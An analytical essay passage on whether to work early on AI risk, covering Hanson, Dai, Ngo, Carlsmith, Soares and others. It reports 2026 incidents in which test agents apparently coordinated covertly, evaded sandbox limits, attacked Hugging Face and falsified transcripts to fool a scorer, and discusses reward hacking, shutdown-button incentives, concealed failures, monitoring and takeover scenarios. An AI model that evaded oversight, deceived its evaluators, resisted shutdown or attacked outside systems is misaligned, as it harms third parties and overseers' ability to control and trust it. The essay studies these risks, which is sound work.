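The two accounts differ most on how much it helps to act early. People can tackle many of the smaller harms in Kasirzadeh's story as they appear, by securing power grids or regulating surveillance. Work on gradual disempowerment is harder to postpone because people would be losing the bargaining power they need to stop it. A general strike, for example, is little threat once people do almost none of the work. That supports acting before most jobs disappear, but not a century before. Some preparation also requires few resources. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major business decisions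 that AI makes, and such records are more useful if they begin while both figures are still low.

### Obedient AI and human values

Wei Dai worries that AI could do what people ask and still damage their values. An image-recognition system that works well on ordinary photographs can fail on unfamiliar ones, or on ones slightly altered to fool it. Dai suspects that human values have similar weak points. Obedient AI might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral judgement couldn't keep up.

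For example, a voter might ask her AI assistant every morning for the best arguments for her own party. The assistant follows every instruction and never lies, but it is extremely good at choosing facts and phrases that she finds convincing. After five years, she supports policies that would once have horrified her.

An AI that shared her values might notice that she didn't want to become a fanatic and warn her, but this requires more than obedience. The developer would have to decide which changes of mind count as corruption and which count as learning, and people disagree about this. Some trust careful reflection more than their instincts, while others think instincts stop people from following a clever theory into mass murder. A company could also lose customers to a rival whose assistant gave fewer warnings.

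People might also use AI to make their present moral mistakes permanent. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. With obedient AI to run their police and write their laws, slave owners in 1800 might have kept slavery going much longer. But people have corrected many of their moral mistakes, including slavery, so losing the ability to change our values is much more dangerous than having flawed ones.

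Hanson answers in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that this kind of worry is more about change in general than about AI. People have had similar fears about immigration, social media, genetic engineering and giving young people too much freedom to question tradition. Anyone who shares these fears, he argues, should try to slow all big changes rather than focus so much on AI. He also thinks that every generation has lost control to the next, so losing control to our successors would be nothing new.

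This is a good reply to the bare complaint that future values will differ from ours. A Roman senator would have hated much of modern morality, but few people today wish he could have prevented it. The reply is weaker against the example of the voter. Parents who disapprove of their children's politics can at least argue with them, and the children have to live with their mistakes. The voter's assistant is a persuasive machine that has more information than she does and is unaffected by the consequences.

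Hanson's reply also doesn't answer the worry about permanent mistakes, because that worry is about too little change. Hanson dislikes the idea of one generation controlling all later ones, so he has a strong reason to oppose using AI to do that. He and Dai should be able to agree on this, even though Hanson is far more relaxed about where free change might lead.

Future people would bear most of the harm from permanent mistakes, and they can't sue anyone or buy insurance against it. The size of the harm would depend on which values won and on whether some values really are better than others. The case that early work would help is mixed. Philosophers have argued about ethics for well over two thousand years, so five more years of work are unlikely to settle it before powerful AI arrives. Keeping important decisions open is more practical. For example, a country that writes rules for AI judges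 could require people to review those rules every ten years, without first deciding what justice is.

### Scale, and choices that are hard to reverse

Adamczewski discussed misuse, great-power war and the erosion of values by competition in his 2019 essay. He agreed that these risks don't crucially depend on a discontinuity, but thought they were "rarely existential in scale". This is clearly correct for most cyberattacks, and even for most pandemics and wars. Permanent dictatorship and permanently mistaken values are more likely to be exceptions, because they could determine the whole future without killing many people.

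Dai worries mainly about this kind of outcome, in which humanity survives but makes poor use of its future. He was told by a critic that AI being more dangerous than anything before it, even when it does what people intend, was an incredibly bold claim and needed equally strong support. Dai answered that civilisation's ability to damage itself has tended to grow with its power, as the world wars and nuclear weapons showed. That trend makes great danger from AI plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how likely any particular catastrophe is.

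A danger can also pass Hanson's test of great harm without threatening humanity's existence. A war that killed 100 million people would easily be bad enough to justify years of preparation.

Some of these problems also may not be specific to AI. People already fight wars, overthrow governments and persuade one another of terrible ideas. Where AI only makes an old danger somewhat worse, the best response may be an old one, such as vaccines or arms control. Someone who accepts this still has a reason to act early, but might donate to a pandemic-preparedness charity instead of an AI research group. The danger is much more specific to AI when it involves replacing soldiers who might refuse an order, or workers whom a state depends on. Earlier technologies reduced the number of people needed for particular jobs, but never for nearly all jobs at once.

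Early leverage depends most on whether people can undo a decision after they learn it was wrong. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is a 95% chance that the model is safe and publishing it brings a benefit of 10, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous and publishing it causes harm of 300. Publishing it today has an expected value of 9.5 − 15, or −5.5. If the company tests the model for a year first, it loses a fifth of the benefit but learns whether the model is dangerous, and the expected value is 0.95 × 8, or 7.6.

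Now suppose the company keeps the weights private and sells access, so it can withdraw the model when something goes wrong. If this reduces the harm from 300 to 30, releasing it today is worth 9.5 − 1.5, or 8, which is slightly better than waiting. The model and the chance of danger are the same in both cases. The year of testing is worth so much in the first case because nobody can take back published weights.

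An army's dependence on systems loyal to one person would be at least as hard to reverse, since that person would control the force needed to undo it. The deaths in a great-power war can't be undone. A country that automates most of its work could in principle retrain people, but this would take decades, and the owners of the AI would have strong reasons to oppose it. A city, however, can replace a biased surveillance system or repair an insecure power grid after discovering the fault, unless many such failures happen together. Hanson's preference for fixing problems as they appear suits faults like these much better than it suits an army's dependence on one person's systems.

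## Whether problems show themselves in time to be fixed

Fixing problems as they appear works only if they appear early enough. Hanson said in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts that he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and he doubted that people had to coordinate anything big ahead of time.

Early signs of a problem are not enough to justify waiting to work on AI risk. Someone also has to act on them in time, and the damage done by then has to be repairable.

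Other people who disagree about AI risk tend to divide over the same questions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, about two thirds of the basic disagreements were over forecasts or over what causes what, and only 11% were over values. The paper compares, for example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the dangers are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy answers that this history is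 a poor guide to a failure that people can't recover from.

### The checkpoints argument

Several well-known sceptics have gone further than Hanson and argued that people will get many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It accepts that superintelligent AI may be possible and may have goals that conflict with ours. But before such an AI could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints:

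1. They build it.
2. They give up control of the resources it needs, such as electricity and chips.
3. They automate the whole economy.
4. They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They fail to shut it down when it becomes threatening.

Since people could intervene at any of these points, the argument concludes that they can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions.

Steven Pinker's advice for dealing with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until the economy could run without them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether, if an AI tried to exterminate people, they wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. He has since changed his mind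 about the danger, mostly because of misuse, and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others.

Swoboda and colleagues find the last four checkpoints unconvincing because they come after the superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They find the first more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to avoid building it. New abilities have surprised developers before, and companies have commercial reasons to play down the risks. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and none did.

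Their case against the later checkpoints is correct for the AI they describe, though it follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence. It applies less to systems that are dangerous but still limited. A company could switch off a system that is brilliant at hacking but poor at long-term planning, if somebody noticed what it was doing. Hanson expects the first serious problems to come from systems like that.

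Having many checkpoints may also help less than expected, because the same pressures may operate at all of them. Suppose there are five, and people have an even chance of stopping at each. If the chances are independent, the probability that they never stop is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that competition between countries is so fierce that people stop at any given checkpoint only 5% of the time, and a 70% chance of a calmer world in which they stop 70% of the time. The average chance of stopping at a checkpoint is still about half, but the probability that they never stop rises to 0.3 × 0.95^5 + 0.7 × 0.3^5, or about 23%.

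### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face without any person telling them to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers and had nothing to do with the agents' work. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other and to reach outside systems.

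Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, by their count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them.

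The damage was serious but limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

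The attack on Hugging Face followed two months of smaller warnings. An agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed such messages, along with forbidden internet access, later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team made repairs, but by 8 July the agents were communicating and using the internet again. The attack began within days. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in and 68 days after the first message.

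OpenAI therefore had the concrete signs Hanson expects, but it didn't connect them. The leaders who handled the July repairs didn't know about the messages another team had seen in May. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests.

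The evidence was also less reliable than it looked. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The falsifications were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. But investigators read the same transcripts, so more thorough falsification could make the next incident much harder to discover.

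### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company meant they were online. In one case, a model published malicious software during its test, and 15 real systems ran it.

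The earliest of these incidents was in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing when contacted, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The newest of the three models involved stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, while the oldest also identified its target as real but carried on. That could mean that newer models behave better, though Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from three incidents. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in a later assessment it wrote that its checks before release had not warned it that "misalignment of this severity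 was present".

OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in many more of its training runs and tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

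These pauses are evidence against the view of Swoboda and colleagues, who inferred from the failed appeal of 2023 that companies would not act responsibly when the stakes were highest. In 2026 two leading companies stopped some of their most valuable work, at considerable cost. But each did so only after its own models had attacked outsiders, and each decided for itself when to resume. Pausing for a few weeks is also much easier than abandoning a system.

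Much of this record arguably supports Hanson's view. The harm was limited, and the companies corrected specific faults that would have been hard to foresee. For instance, OpenAI learned that its agents accepted instructions from one another too readily, and it is now training them to be more suspicious. A researcher who had only an abstract description of AI in 2017 would probably not have made this problem a priority.

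The record is much worse for Hanson's claim that developers have enough reason of their own to be careful. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, and the owners of the 15 systems had never heard of Anthropic's. Lawsuits could compensate them only if they discovered the attack and learned who was responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusually rich and had employees who worked only on safety. A less careful developer might not have searched for such incidents, and so might have found none.

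Known incidents can't be treated as a fair sample, because nobody can count the hidden ones. Suppose there are 20 serious failures in a year, ten that an AI conceals and ten that it makes no effort to hide. If people notice 90% of the open failures but only 10% of the concealed ones, they will see, on average, nine open failures and one concealed one. They might conclude that concealment is rare, even though half of all the failures were concealed.

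### How long a response takes

OpenAI's security team finished its July repairs within days, but those repairs failed almost at once. Finding out why an incident happened takes longer, and passing a law takes years. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months.

The European Union's AI Act shows how those years are spent. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. The proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Legislators added such rules during negotiations, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and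 its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

Hanson's supporters can point out that the first draft missed the technology that would soon matter most, as you would expect of a law written before anyone knew the details. But the early start still saved time. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before proposing anything, and the process had taken just as long, its enforcement powers would have begun in early 2028. The EU gained about a year and a half from a draft that didn't foresee the problem, because it already had a bill to amend. (It might have moved faster after ChatGPT, when the subject was more urgent.)

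How dangerous a five-year delay is depends on how fast the possible damage grows. If the greatest damage that an uncontrolled AI could do doubles every ten years, it grows by about 44% between the proposal and the start of enforcement, and a law designed for the original problem would probably still be useful. If the damage doubles every year, it grows nearly fortyfold over the same period, but by only about 14% in OpenAI's 68 days. So as AI progress speeds up, the slowest institutions are the first to fall behind, while companies might still respond in time.

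The Act also applies mainly to models that companies offer on the European market, but an internal research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Regulators couldn't act on such models until they learned about them, and in July even OpenAI's managers learned late.

### Opposite lessons from COVID-19

Governments can act much faster in an emergency. Italy locked down the whole country in March 2020, less than three weeks after it found its first local outbreak. Richard Ngo, who had called Wei Dai's claims about AI incredibly bold, argued with Dai that year about what the pandemic implied for AI.

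Dai thought the COVID-19 pandemic should make people more pessimistic about how hard others will try to fix a problem once it is obvious, because many people were dying needlessly although governments could see the danger. Ngo said the pandemic had made him a little more optimistic, because quite a few countries were handling it well and he hadn't even been sure that democracies could impose lockdowns. He had also expected food shortages, but essential services kept working.

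Dai replied that a flawed response still leaves plenty of risk. He suggested that, to a first approximation, society's usual response reduces every risk by the same proportion, so a risk that was important before accounting for the response is still important afterwards. For example, if the response removes 80% of each risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe becomes 2% and a 1% chance becomes 0.2%, so the first is still ten times as large as the second.

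This shows that expecting some response isn't enough to dismiss AI risk, but the approximation is poor because people respond better to visible, slow dangers than to hidden, fast ones. If the response removes 95% of the harm from ordinary software accidents but only 20% of the harm from deception by AI, the order of priorities can reverse. The total also matters when choosing between AI risk and something that isn't a risk of this kind, such as treating malaria today.

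Both men were right about part of the pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so a vigorous response to an obvious threat was far from enough. Yet civilisation recovered, as Ngo would have expected. A virus is also easier to fight than AI might be in one important way, because it can't read people's plans or falsify their records.

The vaccines are better evidence about early work than the lockdowns are. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public in December. Vaccine makers could move quickly partly because researchers had worked on messenger RNA for decades and had already studied related coronaviruses. That research was valuable because it dealt with a class of problems, mostly without COVID-19 in mind, and produced methods that companies could adapt within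 days.

### Whether early safety research paid off

People adapted one early AI safety method in a similar way. In June 2017, two months before Hanson's post, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

Their method shows a person two short clips of an AI's behaviour and asks which is better. A second program learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

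*e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))*

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a chance of about 73%. The AI then practises getting higher scores, so the person doesn't have to judge everything it does. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Within about five years, a technique developed partly out of concern about future AI had become a standard part of training commercial assistants.

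The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, had taken a more abstract approach. Its researchers studied idealised agents that choose whatever action best achieves a fixed goal, to find problems that any powerful AI might have. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, is about how to design such an agent so that people can switch it off.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down when somebody presses a button. It gains 6 points by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If the developers raise the reward for shutting down to 12, the agent gains 2 points by getting the button pressed. They could adjust the rewards so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but then it has no reason to keep the button working. None of the solutions Soares and colleagues examined met all their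 requirements.

Nobody uses this mathematics to train today's assistants. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Someone who shares Hanson's view can read the two histories as a fairly clean test, in which research on existing systems proved useful while research on imagined systems produced little that developers could apply.

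People who favour early work would answer that the abstract research was meant to reveal difficulties, and that the off-switch problem is real even if nobody has solved it. They can also fairly claim the 2017 research as early work, since it came years before the products that used it and Hanson was arguing at the time that such efforts could wait. They might accept the lesson that early researchers should test their ideas on whatever systems they have.

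We don't know how much time the early start saved. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots helpful, so somebody else might have developed the same method by 2019 or 2020. By making chatbots useful, the method also helped set off the race that now leaves safety researchers with less time. And it doesn't solve the measurement problem that Christiano described two years later, because a person comparing two answers may prefer the more convincing one even when it is less accurate.

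One cause of the July attack, reward hacking, shows how long a visible problem can stay unsolved. In reward hacking, an AI gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI gives the decade-old example of a program that was supposed to finish a boat race but instead went in circles, collecting the same targets. This was the kind of harmless warning that Hanson hopes for. Researchers studied the problem and companies invested a lot in preventing it, but ten years later OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for more sophisticated reward hacking. This history gives us reason to doubt that problems will be solved soon after people see them, though it also shows that starting early doesn't guarantee success.

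### Alignment research by AI

Some work that took people years may soon become much cheaper. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude developed methods for reducing alignment failures in AI models. The company called the findings encouraging. If AI can invent and test such methods with little human help, there is a stronger case for saving money now and spending it when research is cheaper.

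The study is weaker evidence for waiting than that suggests. The failures were narrower than those in commercial models, and some of the most worrying failures may be so rare or so new that no test for them exists. Anthropic rejected a method if it damaged certain abilities chosen in advance, so an accepted method could still have damaged other abilities. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the July attack grew more common during that kind of training.

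Having AI produce more research helps only if people can tell which results are good. Suppose AI produces 1,000 methods for preventing deception, and 50 of them work. A test that passes 90% of the good methods and 10% of the bad ones will pass 45 good methods and 95 bad ones, so about two thirds of the methods that pass will be useless or worse. If researchers improve the test until it passes only 1% of the bad methods, more than 80% of those that pass will be good. Having AI produce another 1,000 methods would not improve that proportion.

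Work on better tests therefore becomes more valuable as AI gets better at producing ideas. It may also become harder. Anthropic says monitoring models and reducing reward hacking get more difficult as models advance, so the AI progress that makes research cheaper could also increase how much of it is needed.

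## Adding up several reasons for early work

Better tests for deception would help against several dangers that Hanson's critics describe. Developers could use them to catch a system that is waiting for a chance to take over, or one that somebody has secretly made loyal to himself. But these tests would not stop a terrorist from using an obedient model to start a pandemic.

Adding another danger to the list raises the chance that at least one of them happens, unless it merely repeats one already there. But it may not raise the value of a particular piece of early work, so someone who worries about all of these dangers has to calculate that value separately.

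### Lists of ways to fail

The researcher Kaj Sotala analysed the usual story of an AI catastrophe in a 2018 book chapter, which he summarises in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. In that story, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics object that the story depends on too many specific details. Sotala agrees, but argues that other details could take the place of most of them.

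An AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent if it were good enough at a skill such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. It also might not need to escape. Its owners could release it because they wanted to make money, trusted it, or were dying and desperate. Or it could remain officially confined as a company's adviser, with a record so good that no manager dared to overrule it.

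A catastrophe does not require world domination either. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe, by which he means serious global damage with at least ten million deaths. An AI with rivals might settle for this. Suppose it has a 10% chance of succeeding if it attacks now and a 60% chance if it first prepares for a year, but there is a 90% chance that another AI will ruin its plan during that year. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably fail. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems reason like this and do enormous damage before people contain them. Competition makes AI systems reckless in this scenario, whereas Hanson expects it to keep them in check.

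Sotala's summary table lists two levels of advantage, four sources of power and three ways of gaining autonomy, for one AI or several, which makes 48 combinations. These routes to catastrophe are far from independent, because they all involve an AI that acts against people's interests, and a reliable way to prevent that would remove them all.

Wei Dai made a much longer list in 2019. He wrote down 26 main sources of AI risk in a couple of hours, and later additions brought the total to 35. They range from a race that leaves too little time for safety work to a stray minus sign in an AI's goals. Dai warned that some entries were causes or special cases of others, and suggested that someone eventually turn the list into a graph. Daniel Kokotajlo took over maintaining the list in 2020, hoping to make it much more thorough, but later said he had made only one or two edits.

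Dai's four reasons for urgency, in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, also overlap. He argues that:

1. Property rights may not protect people from AIs far more capable than they are, even if no single AI dominates.
2. Aligned AI will probably cost more to design and run, so it may never catch up if misaligned AI comes first.
3. AI's control of the economy may grow quickly by human standards, leaving people little time to solve alignment.
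4. By the time everyone can see that alignment is hard, AI that can manipulate people's beliefs may not be far away.

These four reasons for starting early are better than most of the 35 sources of risk, because each is partly about running out of time. But all four are much weaker if alignment turns out to be easy.

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo sorted the reasons he heard at a conference that year into six arguments. He counted two arguments as distinct if somebody could believe either without the other. The first is the classic argument that a superintelligent AI would pursue some badly specified goal without limit. The last is that AI will have a huge impact, so it is worth finding out how to influence that impact.

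Ngo found six arguments, but this didn't reassure him much, because people who keep a conclusion while changing their reasons for it may have started from the conclusion. He also gave a good reply to this worry, which he credits to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have disagreed about whether the main danger was deliberate use, accidents, a larger chain reaction than expected, or political instability, and still have been right to worry.

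### One shared condition

If the routes are independent and route *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)*

If five routes are independent and each has a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. That chance is 25% if no two can happen together, and 5% if they always happen together.

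Most cases fall in between. Suppose the five routes are possible only if some shared condition holds, and are independent if it does. Each route still has a 5% chance overall.

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it holds | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 20.5% |
| 25% | 20% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 9.7% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

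A shared condition therefore matters little if it is likely to hold. Every route requires AI to become very capable, but after the past year's progress, few people would put the chance of that as low as 5%. The difficulty of alignment is a more important shared condition, because informed people still disagree widely about it. The chance that at least one of Dai's four reasons holds may be only slightly higher than the chance that the strongest one does.

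The expected number of catastrophes is 0.25 in every row of the table, because there are always five routes at 5% each. If the catastrophes are separate wars and pandemics, each killing ten million people, the expected number of deaths is the same however closely the routes are linked. The links matter more if any one of the catastrophes would cause human extinction. Extinction can happen only once, so the risk is then the chance of at least one catastrophe, which does depend on the links.

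### Six steps to disaster, fifteen to safety

Joseph Carlsmith's estimate is the best-known attempt to calculate the probability of a single route. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the danger that AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070. In simplified form, his six premises are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works.
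2. People have strong incentives to build it.
3. Building versions that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

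Carlsmith gave the first premise a 65% chance, the second 80% and the third 40%, which multiply to about 21%. His total for all six was about 5%, so the last three multiply to about 24%. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%.

He puts less emphasis than some earlier writers on extremely rapid progress, self-improvement or one actor dominating the world. His estimate is therefore evidence that someone can take AI risk seriously without relying on a local explosion. But it is one person's guess about the danger, and he explicitly leaves out what anyone could do to reduce it.

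Multiplying these numbers doesn't assume that the premises are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But people are bad at imagining that the earlier premises are true. To judge the fifth premise, for example, you have to picture a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and then ask whether people would recover. Someone who keeps picturing today's world will probably answer too optimistically.

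Many people are also reluctant to give any premise a probability above 90%. This limits the combined probability to 53% with six premises and 35% with ten, even for somebody who is nearly certain of the conclusion. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith accepts that it may affect his estimate. He also accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, since people might, for instance, build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore treats his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. But he rightly adds that people who guess the total directly can overlook how many things have to happen.

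The forecaster Eli Lifland also objects, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that Carlsmith's steps lead readers to ask whether a particular AI will disempower humanity, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody ever deploys such an AI. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying one, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises are 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. That is six times Carlsmith's original total, even though they agree on the first premise and Lifland's probabilities are typically only about 20 percentage points higher.

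Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, so in his estimate all the other routes together add only five to ten percentage points to the risk from the route Carlsmith describes.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) reverses Carlsmith's method. He lists about fifteen things that all have to go right for people to survive, in three groups: the world has to allow a careful developer enough time, researchers have to solve alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI has to tell real solutions from fake ones. If each had an independent 80% chance of going right, the chance of all fifteen going right would be only 3.5%.

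Soares expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he accepts that his requirements are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. If there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent enough to meet every requirement, the chance of survival is at least 10%, however many more problems he lists. He also accepts that a very good technical solution might make some of the other requirements unnecessary. He still puts the chance of ruin above 90%, mostly because he thinks humanity is far from competent. His main example is the United States government's early response to COVID-19.

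One commenter noticed that failing to align an AI leads to ruin only if that AI can defeat humanity, a premise Soares left out and seems to treat as certain. Rob Bensinger defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass, since evolution never selected people for their ability to do science. He may be right, but the argument still depends on this premise. If the chance of defeat were 50%, the fifteen requirements would imply a 48% chance of ruin instead of 96.5%.

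Carlsmith's format tends to make catastrophe look unlikely, while Soares's tends to make survival look unlikely. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, shows that estimates can vary widely even within a single format. It describes four ways to survive: AI stops improving for technical reasons, humanity bans further development, powerful AI has acceptable goals, or people can reliably detect and disable AI with unacceptable goals. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%.

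Engineers combine both forms in a fault tree, a standard diagram for analysing accidents at nuclear power plants. An event in the tree may require several conditions together or only one of several. Barrett and Baum (2016) draw a fault tree for AI risk in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. In their tree, a catastrophe requires all of six conditions, including that somebody builds an AI able to improve itself and that containment fails. But there are several ways to build the AI, and any one of them is enough. They assign no probabilities because they thought most were too uncertain.

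An example with invented numbers shows how such a tree can help identify where work would help most. Suppose there are three independent ways to build the dangerous AI, each with a 20% chance, so the chance that somebody succeeds is 48.8%. Containment then fails half the time, and the remaining conditions hold 40% of the time, so the overall chance is 9.8%. Closing off one of the three ways reduces it to 7.2%, while halving the chance that containment fails reduces it to 4.9%. A long list of alternatives can therefore be a reason to work on what they have in common.

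### Must each argument stand alone?

Adding up the arguments doesn't help if the probabilities are too high to begin with. In 2020 Ngo told Dai that most of the arguments on his list fell "far short of any reasonable credibility threshold". Ngo argued that arguments about the future have to invent new concepts, so almost all of them fail in ways that nobody notices at first. He thought an argument deserved even moderate credence only after somebody had set out its assumptions and looked hard for mistakes. Most of Dai's hadn't received even one critical blog post. Ngo suspected a halo effect, in which the few arguments that people had examined made the others seem more credible.

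This is a serious problem for long lists. Someone who finds none of Dai's 35 sources of risk convincing may still be reluctant to give any of them less than 1%. If she gives each one 1% and treats them as independent, she gets a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the 35 are really seven dangers, each described in five ways, then giving each danger 1% results in a total of less than 7%.

Ngo also asked whether Dai had considered if each argument would still be convincing were the others false, for example if Yudkowsky was wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano was wrong about influence-seeking AI. Dai answered that he had written many of them with that situation in mind. Those arguments concern a future in which developers have built AI that does what its users intend, and things go badly anyway. Ngo accepted this and retracted the question, but not his demand for more careful arguments.

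Dai won that point, but it supports only the arguments about obedient AI. Those arguments can still hold if alignment turns out to be easy, but most of his four reasons for urgency can't.

The two then disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Dai started from a high probability that building anything smarter than humans is dangerous unless people know exactly what they are doing, including politically. Ngo thought the burden falls on anyone who proposes a way for the world to end. Dai compared Ngo's position to that of someone before the nuclear age who saw only one well-developed argument against nuclear weapons, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and so concluded that any bomb that couldn't do this was safe enough to build.

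Ngo imagined someone a thousand years ago warning that the most important task was progress in "metatheology", or that the corruption of honour threatened humanity's existence. He argued that to show we aren't making the same kind of mistake, we have to describe our concepts more clearly than that person could have described theirs. He found the ideas in three of Dai's posts too abstract for him to be confident that they would apply to real AI. Dai offered to amend his posts as people raised objections, but Ngo doubted that anyone could turn a vague argument into a good one by patching it.

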